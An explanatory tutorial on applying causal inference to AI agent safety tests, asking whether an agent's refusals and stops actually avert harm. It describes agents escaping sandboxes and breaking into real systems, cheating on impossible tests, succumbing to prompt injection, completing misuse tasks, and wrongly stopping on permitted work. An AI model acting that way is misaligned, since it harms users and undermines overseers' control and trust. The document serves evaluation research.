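# How to test whether an AI agent's choices change outcomes

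## What it means for a choice to change an outcome

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions through tools, such as running commands on a server, changing records in a database or cancelling a customer's order. Sometimes an agent should hold back. If it is asked to delete a company's live database, for example, it should refuse, or at least ask a person first. A safety test can score that behaviour by giving the agent a dangerous request and recording whether it held back. That score doesn't show whether anything turned out better because the agent held back. A person might have noticed the problem a minute later, or a much simpler program might have held back too. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, studies what difference an action made. Its basic ideas were published a century before anyone applied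 them to AI agents.

### Agents, episodes and stops

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one case, from the request to the final state. A *decision point* is a moment in an episode when the agent either takes a consequential action or does not. A *stop* is any choice not to take the action at a decision point, whether by refusing, abstaining, quitting the task or handing it over to a person. The *outcome* is what happens afterwards in the world, or in a test's simulated environment, as distinct from what the agent did or said.

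Knowing that a rule would stop an agent is not enough to tell whether the stop would change the outcome. In a toy episode from *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent takes four steps, and a second model scores their risk as 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The people who run the agent are considering a rule that would end the episode at the first score above 0.94, which is at the third step. Suppose the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run. The stop would have prevented harm at the fourth step but come too late for harm at the second, and we can't tell from the log which of these happened.

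The *comparator* is whatever takes the agent's place when someone asks what would have happened otherwise. It can be a weaker agent, a fixed rule, a person or nothing at all. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so the claim "the agent prevented an outage" is incomplete until it names a comparator. *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026) compares three arrangements for consequential decisions such as those of judges: the human alone, the human with an AI recommendation, and the AI alone. An AI system could do well against one of these and badly against another without contradiction.

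### A thousand server changes

In this hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to make changes to its servers. Of 1,000 changes, 100 are hazardous, meaning that they can take a service down, and 900 are harmless. Each change is one case with a single decision point, where the agent either makes the change or stops. Agent A is the agent under test, and Agent B, a weaker agent, is the comparator. The two agents choose as follows on the same 1,000 changes.

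| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous changes stopped (of 100) | 90 | 80 |
| Hazardous changes that go ahead | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless changes stopped (of 900) | 45 | 27 |
| Harmless changes that go ahead | 855 | 873 |

After the agent's decision, a separate check catches 70% of the hazardous changes that go ahead, in time to undo them. The other 30% cause an outage. The check works the same way whichever agent handled the change. Stopped changes and harmless changes cause no outages.

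Let the outcome Y be 1 if a change leads to an outage and 0 if it does not. Y doesn't count the review work and delay caused by stopping harmless changes. The table gives only totals, so it doesn't show how many of the 80 hazardous changes that B stopped were also among the 90 that A stopped. The overlap could be anywhere from 70 to 80.

### Two potential outcomes, one observation

For any one change, Y(A) is the outcome if agent A handles it, and Y(B) is the outcome if agent B does. The effect of using A instead of B on that change is Y(A) − Y(B). Y counts outages, so a negative effect favors A. An effect of −1 means the change would cause an outage under B but not under A.

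Statisticians call Y(A) and Y(B) *potential outcomes* because, as Imbens and Rubin explain in their textbook on causal inference, only one of them ever comes about. Jerzy Neyman worked out the idea for crop trials in 1923, before it had this name, in a Polish paper published in English as Splawa-Neyman's *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1990). He divided a field into equal plots and gave each plot a list of "unknown potential yields", one for each variety of the crop, although a plot can grow only one variety in a season. Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) discussed how to estimate effects both with and without an experiment, and Holland named the general framework "Rubin's model".

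Writing Y(A) for a single change assumes that its outcome does not depend on which agent handled the other changes. This assumption fails if A stops so many changes that the resulting queue delays an urgent repair elsewhere. Statisticians call this kind of dependence *interference*.

Holland called the central difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. His example is a fourth-grade child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The child's test score at the end of the year is recorded, but nobody can ever observe the score the same child would have had after the standard programme. Similarly, if A stops a server change, the company knows that no outage followed, but it cannot observe what would have happened under B, and more detail in A's log would not reveal it.

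Holland saw two ways around the problem, both resting on assumptions that cannot be fully checked against the data. The laboratory approach is to argue that something else can stand in for the missing outcome. His example was a light switch. When someone flicks it off and then on, almost anyone will accept that the difference is the effect of the switch. This assumes that the room responds the same way now as it did a moment ago, and that the earlier flick does not affect the later result. The laboratory approach can also use two units, prepared so carefully alike that one can stand in for the other.

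Software suits this approach unusually well, because testers can often reset a test environment to its starting state before running a second agent. (They can't do this with production servers after an outage.) But an agent's behavior varies between runs in a way that a light switch's mostly does not. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable skills for agents, points out that runs vary even on a fixed task, because of random sampling in the model, differences in how the servers run it, and changes in the environment. Evaluators therefore have to distinguish the outcome of a single run from the expected outcome over many runs of the same configuration on the same task. A single run gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate of the expected outcome. If A stops a change and B lets it through, part of that difference may be luck,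 and a second pair of runs could give the opposite result.

The statistical way gives up on the single case and asks for an average. The average effect over all changes is

E[Y(A) − Y(B)] = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)],

where E stands for the average. This looks like trivial algebra, but the right-hand side no longer requires both outcomes for the same change. Some changes can provide information about the average under A, and *different* changes can provide information about the average under B. The price is that an average may describe any particular case badly. If A prevents outages on some changes and causes them on others, the average effect can be near zero while hardly any single effect is.

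### The effect of the stop and the effect of the agent

So far we have compared agents, but we can also make a narrower comparison between one agent's choices. The *effect of the stop* is the difference between the outcome if this agent stops and the outcome if it goes ahead from the same state. The *effect of the agent* is the difference between the outcome with this agent and the outcome with the comparator on the same cases. The two effects can easily differ, as four imaginary hazardous changes show.

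| A's choice | B's choice | Later check, if the change goes ahead | Y(A) | Y(B) | Effect of A's stop | Effect of A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Misses it | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Stop | Go ahead | Misses it | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stop | Go ahead | Catches it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead | Stop | Misses it | 1 | 0 | (no stop) | +1 |

For the change in the top row, A's stop prevented an outage, in the sense that going ahead would have caused one. But using A instead of B made no difference, because B would have stopped too. A report that an agent "prevented an outage" could therefore describe the effect of the stop, which is needed to judge whether the agent should have gone ahead, or the effect of the agent, which is needed to decide whether to pay for A when B is available.

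Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, draw a parallel distinction in longer episodes. The choices they study are made *about* an agent from outside, for instance whether to review a proposed tool call before it runs, but the logic carries over. They define the effect of one intervention at decision point t, given everything recorded so far (the history h), as

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h],

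where 1 means intervening at that point, 0 means not intervening, and π is the rule that governs all later interventions. Separately, they define the gain from following a rule through the whole episode, compared with never intervening. In their running case, a customer-support agent proposes to cancel an order. The single-decision effect concerns reviewing this one cancellation. The gain of the rule concerns reviewing every cancellation.

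Sawarni and colleagues warn that adding up the single-decision effects generally does not give the gain of the rule, because an intervention changes what comes after it. An agent that meets a refusal may try another command, give up, or arrive at decision points it would otherwise never have reached. The formula needs the symbol π for the same reason, because the value of a review now can depend on whether there will be another one later. The server example avoids this problem because it has only one decision point per change, so A and B can differ in outcome only through that one choice.

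### Hard cases go to the stronger model

The company can't compare its agents simply by looking up how they have done, because one may have been given riskier changes than the other. Suppose both are in service, and a triage rule sensibly sends the changes that look risky to A, the stronger agent. Each agent handles 500 changes. Of the 100 hazardous ones, 90 go to A and 10 go to B. If each agent stops hazardous changes at its usual rate, A lets 9 through and B lets 2 through, even though A stops a larger share of the hazardous changes it receives.

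On the logs alone, then, the stronger agent let through more than four times as many hazardous changes as the weaker one, out of the same number handled. Because the later check treats both agents alike, expected outages stand in the same proportion. Yet A is the better of the two at catching hazards, by construction. Had B handled A's 500 changes, it would have let 18 hazardous ones through. The observed gap therefore splits in two:

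9 − 2 = (9 − 18) + (18 − 2), or +7 = −9 + 16.

The −9 is A's effect on the changes it received. The +16 is how much more dangerous A's changes were than B's to begin with, which has nothing to do with either agent's skill. Holland splits the raw gap this way for the case where the effect is the same on every unit, and calls the gap the "prima facie causal effect" to distinguish it from the real effect.

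This is *confounding*, because the apparent risk of the change influences both which agent gets the case and how the case turns out. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about routers, programs that send each user's query to one of several language models. If harder queries go to the larger model, a naive comparison of the logs can make that model look worse. Collecting more logs does not remove the bias, because the triage rule introduces the same bias into every new batch.

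An agent can also sort the cases itself. A stopped the changes that looked hazardous and let the others through, so the difference in outcomes between the two groups can be measured, but it isn't the effect of stopping. Zhang makes this objection to studies that compare the tasks on which an agent looked something up with the tasks on which it did not.

### Letting chance decide

The solution is to assign changes in a way that doesn't depend on anything connected with the outcome. If 500 of the 1,000 changes are drawn at random for A and the rest go to B, the assignment doesn't depend on the apparent risk, the time of day, or any feature of a change that nobody recorded. On average, A and B then each get 50 hazardous changes. A lets 5 of them through on average and B lets 10 through, which is the same two-to-one ratio as in the first table.

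In Holland's terms, random assignment makes it plausible that the assignment of cases to agents is independent of both potential outcomes. The average of Y(A) over the cases assigned to A then equals, in expectation, the average of Y(A) over all the cases, and the same is true for B. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the average effect without running any case through both agents.

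Neyman compared potential outcomes as early as 1923, in a model of a crop trial with one urn for each variety. Each urn holds one ball per plot, labeled with the yield that plot would produce if planted with that variety. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the other urns, because each plot can grow only one variety. Neyman proved that the expected difference between the average yields drawn from two urns equals the true difference between the two varieties' average yields over the whole field.

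Drawing lots splits the hazardous changes evenly only on average. In any one draw, A's share of the 100 will nearly always fall between 40 and 60, so chance could make A look somewhat worse or better than it is. The likely size of this error can be calculated, and it shrinks relative to the total as cases accumulate, whereas the bias from a triage rule does not shrink. Sometimes nobody can draw lots, as when an incident is already over. Rubin advised randomising whenever possible, but considered carefully controlled nonrandomised data a reasonable and necessary basis for estimating effects in many cases.

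## Why a correct stop does not show that it mattered

In the server example, agent A correctly stops 90 of the 100 hazardous changes. To find how many outages that prevented, we also need to know which of those 90 changes agent B would have stopped, and which would have caused an outage if they had gone ahead.

### A formula for harm averted

Take one case with a single decision point. Let S_A be 1 if agent A stops and 0 if it goes ahead, and let S_B be the same for agent B. Let Y(go) be the harm that follows if the action goes ahead, Y(stop) the harm that follows if it does not, and

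h = Y(go) − Y(stop).

The quantity h is the effect of the stop with its sign reversed, so a positive value means stopping helps. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines the harm of one action relative to another as a difference between potential outcomes. In the server example, h is 1 for a hazardous change that the later check would miss and 0 for every other change. In other settings h can be negative, such as when an agent blocks an urgent security fix.

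If A goes ahead, the harm is Y(go). If A stops, the harm is Y(stop), which equals Y(go) − h. One line covers both possibilities, and the same line holds for B:

Y(A) = Y(go) − S_A × h
Y(B) = Y(go) − S_B × h

Subtracting the first line from the second removes Y(go), and averaging over all cases gives

harm averted = E[Y(B) − Y(A)] = E[(S_A − S_B) × h].

The bracket is zero whenever the two agents make the same choice, so only *discordant cases*, where they choose differently, contribute. A case where only A stops adds h, and a case where only B stops subtracts it. A therefore averts no harm compared with B if both agents stop on exactly the same cases, however good those stops are. The same is true if stopping never changes the harm, even when the agents choose differently.

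The derivation uses the same Y(go) and Y(stop) for both agents, which assumes that the agents affect the outcome only through the stop. That would be false if A's refusals came with a warning that led an engineer to fix the underlying fault, or if B went ahead but made the change more clumsily than A would have. The estimated effect of the stop would then include a difference that came from something else.

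S also has to record whether the action went ahead, which can differ from what the agent wrote. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examines ASB, a benchmark that counts an attack as successful when the agent uses a harmful tool. In 5–28% of these successes, the agent also refused. An attempt to stop can also fail for technical reasons. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), a review of incidents and safety evaluations, describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task. A misconfiguration made the abort command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

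### Counting outages in the server example

An agent that never stops would let all 100 hazardous changes through, and the later check would miss 30 of them. The outage figures below are expected values.

| | Never stops | Agent B | Agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stops | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong stops | 0 | 27 | 45 |
| Hazardous changes that go ahead | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Outages | 30 | 6 | 3 |

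A averts 27 outages compared with never stopping, but a company that already has B would avert only 3 more by switching to A. The switch would also add 18 wrong stops, or six for each extra outage averted. B makes 27 wrong stops to avert 24 outages, just over one each. Switching to A is worthwhile only if an outage does more harm than six needless delays.

Of A's 135 stops, 90 (67%) were correct, but only 27 of the 135 (20%) averted an outage. The later check would have caught the other 63 hazardous changes, and the remaining 45 changes were harmless.

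Agent A's advantage of 3 outages doesn't depend on how much the two agents' stops overlap, as long as the check misses 30% of each group. If A stops every hazardous change that B stops, plus ten more, then choosing A over B prevents 3 outages and causes none. If both agents stop the same 70 changes, but A also stops 20 that B doesn't and B stops 10 that A doesn't, then choosing A prevents 6 outages and causes 3 others. The overlap matters if the outages affect different customers.

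### The weaker agent might have stopped too

Weaker agents also stop, though less often. Bouke cites a test of nine models on 1,036 tasks that researchers had made impossible by removing a tool each task needed. Depending on the model, the agents wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. Even the model that stopped least often was therefore right to stop about a quarter of the time, and on those tasks, replacing it with a better model that also stopped would have made no difference.

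In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) ran the same coding agent with and without a set of written safety rules that they had derived from past failures. They used 100 tasks, each containing one step designed to provoke bad behavior, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and ran every task three times in each condition. The agent handled the planted step correctly in 188 of 300 runs with the rules and 75 of 300 without them, so the rules' effect was a gain of 113 runs rather than 188.

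In a task-by-task comparison, abnormal behavior, such as changing files outside the task, appeared both with and without the rules on 33 tasks and in neither condition on 23. It appeared only without the rules on 41 tasks and only with them on 3. The rules clearly helped, but on 56 of the 100 tasks they didn't change whether abnormal behavior appeared. Reviewers who read the 300 runs with the rules found no effect attributable to the rules in 139 (46%). The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, and they judged the agent's conduct, which may or may not have led to damage later.

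Counting stops can also mislead when agents differ in how safely they behave without stopping. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky scenarios, with another language model simulating the tools. It compared the models' usual behavior with their behavior when told to quit if unsure. With the instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and scored 2.23 out of 3 for safety, while GPT-5 quit only 12% and scored 2.13. GPT-5 scored nearly as high with far fewer stops mostly because it was already safer without the instruction, scoring 1.80 to Claude 4 Sonnet's 1.02.

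Helpfulness scores barely fell across the 12 models, and Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the agents were largely quitting tasks they would have failed or mishandled anyway. But quitting can avert harm only when the agent would have mishandled the task, not when it would have failed harmlessly. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the scores. The instruction may also have made the agents more careful on tasks they did not quit, in which case part of the improvement didn't come from quitting.

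### Safety through incompetence

An agent can go along with a harmful request and still do no harm because it can't complete the task. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) called this "security by incompetence". They tested how agents that use websites respond to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent will read. The attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even leading agents often failed to do everything the attacker wanted.

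This breaks the assumption that the agents differ only in whether they stop. Let c_A and c_B be the probabilities that each agent completes the action if it tries, and suppose that a failed attempt does no more harm than a stop. The formula becomes

harm averted = E[((1 − S_B) × c_B − (1 − S_A) × c_A) × h],

which reduces to the earlier one when both agents always complete what they try. Suppose B botches half of the hazardous changes it attempts, leaving the servers as they were. Ten of its 20 then take effect, the check misses 3, and B causes as many outages as A. A still makes ten more correct stops than B, but averts no more outages. (B would presumably botch many harmless changes as well, and Y does not count that cost.)

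The best evidence on this comes from *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight phone agents 684 moments at which the next action could do damage, such as a screen asking for payment. The paper classed each proposed action as safe, unsafe or neither. AutoGLM 9B, the weakest agent at ordinary phone tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, chose the unsafe action at similar rates, 9.5% and 10.4%. But Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%, because AutoGLM did nothing relevant in the other 71.5%.

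Agents looked safer when Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from a subset of 200 cases. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the rate of taking no relevant action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Across the eight agents, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.906) but only weakly with choosing the safe action when they did act (0.239). Eight agents is a small sample for a correlation. The figures also describe choices rather than damage, because nobody carried out the proposed actions.

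Other settings show the same pattern. *CapLite* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against four small models running with a defense called DRIFT, but the models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks on which they were attacked. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) studies attacks through the instruction files that coding agents load. Only 13–15% of the failed attacks involved an explicit refusal. More often, the agent overlooked the malicious step or didn't commit to it.

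Testers can check for incompetence by seeing whether the agent can do the task when it is allowed to. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) does this with "capability twins", versions of the original task that supply the missing permission or resource. If an agent completes the twin, inability probably isn't why it held back on the original. If it fails the twin, it may be incapable or just overcautious.

Harm is still avoided when an agent is too weak to carry it out, so outcome measurements should account for incompetence. But that incompetence may not last. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), four of five phone agents completed at least 78% of misuse tasks and almost never refused. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that act in the physical world. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, and none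 of the models tested ever refused.

A measurement of how much A averts compared with a weak agent can go out of date when the weak agent gets an upgrade, even if A's behavior hasn't changed. More capable agents are not always more dangerous, though. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) describes a type of attack that worked mainly on the newest and strongest models, but GPT-5.1 was almost immune to it.

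### A later barrier might have caught it

The later check in the server example makes 63 of A's 90 correct stops unnecessary for preventing outages. Real systems have similar barriers, including permission settings, isolated test environments and human reviewers. To see how much these barriers matter, testers need to record attempts and effects separately.

Bouke splits the chance of an out-of-bounds effect into the chance that the agent attempts it and the chance that the attempt succeeds in its environment. He cites an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which agents running on one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in 41%. In another evaluation he cites, an agent made such an attempt in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. If the agent had stopped before the attempt in all 23 runs, a test that scored its choices would have shown 23 fewer attempts, but the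 number of prohibited effects would have fallen by only 3.

Published incidents overrepresent barrier failures, because an attempt that a barrier blocks is much less likely to be published. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's permitted scope, but we can't conclude from this that barriers fail nine times out of ten. The reports also don't give the number of attempts that were blocked before one succeeded.

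A stop can also come too late. In one of the incidents, an Anthropic research model ended its attack when it realized that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its exercise. Stopping may have limited further damage, but the break-in had already happened. When many agents take part in one incident, a single agent's stop may change little because the others carry on.

### The refused user might have gone elsewhere

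If an agent refuses a request, the person who made it can try another agent or do the job by hand. The harm can then happen anyway, so Y(stop) is no longer zero. Suppose engineers manually carry out half of the hazardous changes that either agent stops, and the later check works as before. With A in service, the expected number of outages rises from 3 to 16.5, because 45 of the 90 stopped changes go ahead and the check misses 13.5 of them. With B, it rises from 6 to 18. A now prevents 13.5 outages compared with never stopping, and 1.5 compared with B.

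The one-half is an invented figure. The real one would depend on how determined the users are and what else they can use. The phone-agent results in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* suggest that a user refused by the one cautious agent could have found four more willing ones, but they don't show how many refused users look for an alternative. A test that ends at the refusal can't measure that either. The company would have to keep tracking the request after the agent refuses it, for instance by checking whether the same change reached the servers within the next day.

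### Most evaluations record stops or effects, not both

To estimate harm averted, a tester needs to know at least what the agent chose and what happened afterwards in the same cases. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026. Researchers recorded an out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification in 87 of them. They treated safe stopping as a separate outcome in 26, and did both in only 20.

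These counts are somewhat uncertain. The 87 cases include both real effects outside the agent's scope and cheating on a task, and a second reading of a sample agreed only moderately with the first on how to classify stopping. Depending on how the unclear cases are classified, between 19 and 27 did both, which is still about a fifth to a quarter.

Bouke treats the possible endings as *competing hazards*, a term from the statistics of survival times. At each attempt, an agent has some chance of completing the task properly, some chance of stopping safely and some chance of escaping its permitted scope. Otherwise it tries again. If these chances stay constant and nothing else cuts the run short, the probability that it eventually ends in an escape is

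escape chance ÷ (completion chance + stop chance + escape chance).

Suppose an agent's task is impossible, and at each attempt the agent has a 2% chance of escaping and a 2% chance of stopping. Half of all runs will end in an escape. If the chance of stopping rises to 6%, a quarter will. But if the environment blocks every attempt to escape, no runs will end in an escape, however often the agent stops. You therefore can't tell from the stop rate alone how much harm the stops prevented.

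*ImpossibleBench*, one of the evaluations in the review, uses tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let GPT-5 flag a task for a person instead, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks. But according to Bouke, they didn't record the flags as a separate outcome, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from flagging and how much from other changes in the agent's behavior.

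### What a demonstration can show

Someone might object that the test is meant to show that the agent *can* stop, because there may be no later check to catch the hazard if it doesn't. This is a good objection when there is no later check. Without the later check in the server example, every hazardous change that goes ahead would cause an outage. A would then avert 90 outages compared with never stopping and 10 compared with B. All 90 of its correct stops would avert an outage, so the 67% of stops that were correct would also be the share that mattered.

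An agent's own stop sometimes does matter, because other safeguards can be missing or fail. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines 632 AI incidents in which a way of stopping the system was possible but absent, and sorts them by whether the missing element was legal or technical. It was technical in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm and nearly always legal in cases of economic harm, where the means to stop the system usually existed but the authority to use them did not. In 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet. Google's Gemini broke into real systems in three cases and stopped each time once it recognized that the target was real. Because the isolation had already been breached, these stops mattered more than they would have inside a working sandbox. The reports state that the agent carried on in 13 of the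 22 incidents.

A failed demonstration can be more informative than a successful one. An agent that never stops has S_A = 0 on every case, so as long as stopping never makes things worse, it cannot avert any harm by stopping, regardless of the comparator or the barriers behind it. An agent that does stop may or may not avert harm. Stopping in a test also doesn't establish what the agent will do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even if a competent agent understands its original environment perfectly, watching its behavior there may not be enough to rule out any of its possible choices in a new one.

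## Ruling out agents that stop for the wrong reason

An agent can score well on a safety test without noticing any hazards. It might refuse nearly everything, or it might have crashed and done nothing. Before the company compares agent A with agent B, it should check that A's stops depend on the hazards. The easiest way is to score a few trivial policies on the same test. With slightly more effort, the company can test A on each hazardous case with and without the hazard.

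### Policies that ignore the case

A *trivial policy* is a rule whose choices don't depend on the case. Four are worth scoring: always stop, never stop, stop at random at the same rate as the agent being tested, and do nothing, which means returning an empty reply without using any tools. In the server example, doing nothing has the same effect on outages as always stopping, but nobody receives a refusal.

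| | Hazardous changes stopped (of 100) | Harmless changes stopped (of 900) | Correct choices (of 1,000) | Outages averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Always stop, or do nothing | 100 | 900 | 100 | 30 |
| Stop at random, 13.5% of the time | 13.5 | 121.5 | 792 | 4 |
| Agent A | 90 | 45 | 945 | 27 |

Always stopping averts three more outages than A does, so a report that gave only the number of outages averted would rank an agent that does nothing above A. That agent would also score higher on a test of only the 100 hazardous changes, with 100% to A's 90%. Overall accuracy has the opposite problem because most changes are harmless. An agent that never stops makes the correct choice 90% of the time but averts no outages.

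A stops 135 of the 1,000 changes, or 13.5%. A policy that stopped the same number at random would catch 13.5 hazardous changes on average and avert about 4 outages. The rest of A's 27 come from where it stops. In the notation of the previous section, where S is 1 if the agent stops and h is the harm that stopping would prevent,

harm averted compared with never stopping = E[S × h] = E[S] × E[h] + Cov(S, h).

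The first term is the benefit of stopping at random as often as the agent does. The second is the covariance, which is positive when the agent stops more often in cases where stopping helps. Per 1,000 changes, A averts 27 outages, of which 4.05 come from the first term and 22.95 from the second. An agent that always stops averts 30, all from the first term, because its covariance is zero.

Testers can calculate these figures from the case labels and the agent's stop rate, without running a model. In a small test, though, a random policy can score well by chance. Suppose a test has 10 hazardous and 10 harmless cases, and an agent stops in 8 of the hazardous ones and 4 of the harmless ones. If those 12 stops were assigned at random, they would catch at least 8 hazards about one time in twelve. Testers can estimate this probability by shuffling the agent's stops among the cases many times and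 counting how often the shuffled stops catch at least as many hazards as the agent did. Shuffling A's 135 stops would nearly always catch between 7 and 20 hazards, so chance can't explain the 90 that A caught.

### The do-nothing agent on τ-bench

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark that tests agents on customer-service tasks, with one set for an airline and another for a retailer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reported that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

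In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were impossible by design. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that can't be changed, and the right response is to look up the rules and decline. τ-bench graded these tasks by checking that the agent had left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed them all. Only 6% of the retail tasks were impossible, so doing nothing scored much lower there.

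This grading works as a record of outcomes, because the ticket stays as it was whether the agent understood the rules or crashed. But a pass isn't evidence that the agent recognized the problem, and we can't tell from the 35% how many of the GPT-4o agent's passes came from recognizing it and how many from giving up.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Some of its tasks have no valid answer, and the language model that graded the replies accepted an empty one as correct. On τ-bench, another trivial agent, which recited the entire database, passed a further 2% of airline tasks because the grader only checked whether the reply contained the right text. Later versions of these benchmarks may have fixed the flaws. A builder can catch such flaws before release by running the do-nothing agent and reporting its score beside other agents'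 scores.

### Giving each hazard a harmless twin

An agent can beat every trivial policy and still stop for the wrong reason. Suppose hazardous server changes usually come with longer descriptions than harmless ones. An agent that stopped on every long description would catch far more hazards than one that stopped at random, without understanding any of them.

Testers can check why an agent stops by writing each case twice and changing one detail. They might ask the agent to delete the test database in one version and the live database in the other, keeping every other word the same. If the agent deletes the test database but stops at the live one, it must be responding to that difference. An agent that stops at any mention of deletion will stop both times, including at the test database, where it should have gone ahead.

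This applies Holland's laboratory approach to the agent's choice instead of the outcome. The testers decide where the hazard goes, so its presence doesn't depend on anything else about the case. The average effect of the hazard on the agent's choice is the agent's stop rate on the hazardous versions minus its stop rate on the harmless twins. In the server example, A stops 90% of hazardous changes and 5% of harmless ones, a difference of 85 percentage points. The difference would probably be smaller on real twins, because a harmless twin looks much more like a hazard than an ordinary harmless change does.

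The harmless twin also helps identify agents that stop only because they lack the ability to act, as V³AST-Bench's capability twins do. An agent that can't delete databases will fail to delete the test database too.

### How AgentAbstain builds and scores its pairs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of this kind in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as sending email, managing files and moving money. They started each pair with a task that the agent should carry out, then changed exactly one thing: the request, the data in the environment, or the tools.

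The changes fall into eight categories. In five of them, which cover 166 of the 263 pairs, the agent could notice the problem before it uses any tool. For example, the changed request may be to send "the patient's record" without naming the patient, or to send a Slack message when the agent has only email tools. In the other three, which cover the remaining 97 pairs, the problem appears only during the work. For example, an agent clearing out a temporary folder may find files marked as critical and not to be deleted.

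GPT-5.4 generated the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, partly by looking for reasons the agent would not need to stop. The builders then executed the planned steps of each should-act task in its environment and discarded any pair whose should-act version could not be completed. Without this check, an agent might fail the should-act version because the task was broken. Three people independently reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

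About half the tasks require the agent to change something, and the rest require only information. For tasks that require a change, Liu and colleagues score each run in two ways. A program searches the log for the critical actions, such as the call that sends the email. GPT-5.4 reads the agent's final reply, without seeing the log, and judges whether the agent refused or asked for clarification. To pass the should-stop version, the agent must take none of the critical actions and must also say that it is stopping or ask a question. For tasks that require only information, the reply is all the agent produces, so the score depends only on GPT-5.4's judgment.

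The main score is *paired accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the agent gets both versions right. Always stopping and never stopping both score zero. So does doing nothing, which fails even the should-stop version because it produces no refusal. A policy that stops at random with probability p, whichever version it receives, gets a pair right with probability

p × (1 − p),

which is never more than 25%, the value at p = 1/2. At A's stop rate of 13.5%, it would be under 12%.

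### Seventeen models on the pairs

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, getting 59.5% of pairs right. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. Every model therefore did better than is possible with content-blind guessing, but 13 got fewer than half the pairs right.

Most of the failures were on should-stop tasks. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the should-act tasks and 59.1% of the should-stop tasks. They failed 19.4% of the should-act tasks, so they wrongly stopped on at most 19.4%, and the hazard raised their stop rate by at least 39.7 points (59.1 − 19.4). The increase was larger if some of those failures were botched attempts.

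The two leading models reached the same score by opposite routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of should-act tasks and 65.4% of should-stop tasks, against 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus 4.7. The lower bound on the hazard's effect is almost identical for both, at about 56 points. Opus 4.7 was simply readier to stop, which a test containing only hazards would have mistaken for better judgment. (That difference in readiness needs separate handling when testers compare two agents' outcomes.)

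The models missed some hazards much more often than others. On average, they handled 67% of pairs correctly when the should-stop version lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% when it contained two contradictory sources of information. They refused should-stop versions about equally often whether or not a mistake would change anything. The judge counted 63.0% of replies as refusals when the task would have altered the environment and 62.0% when it asked only for a report.

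Being good at the tasks didn't help much either. 15 of the 17 models were slightly less likely to pass the should-stop version of a pair when they passed the should-act version, although for most of them the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Newer models were not consistently better. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping.

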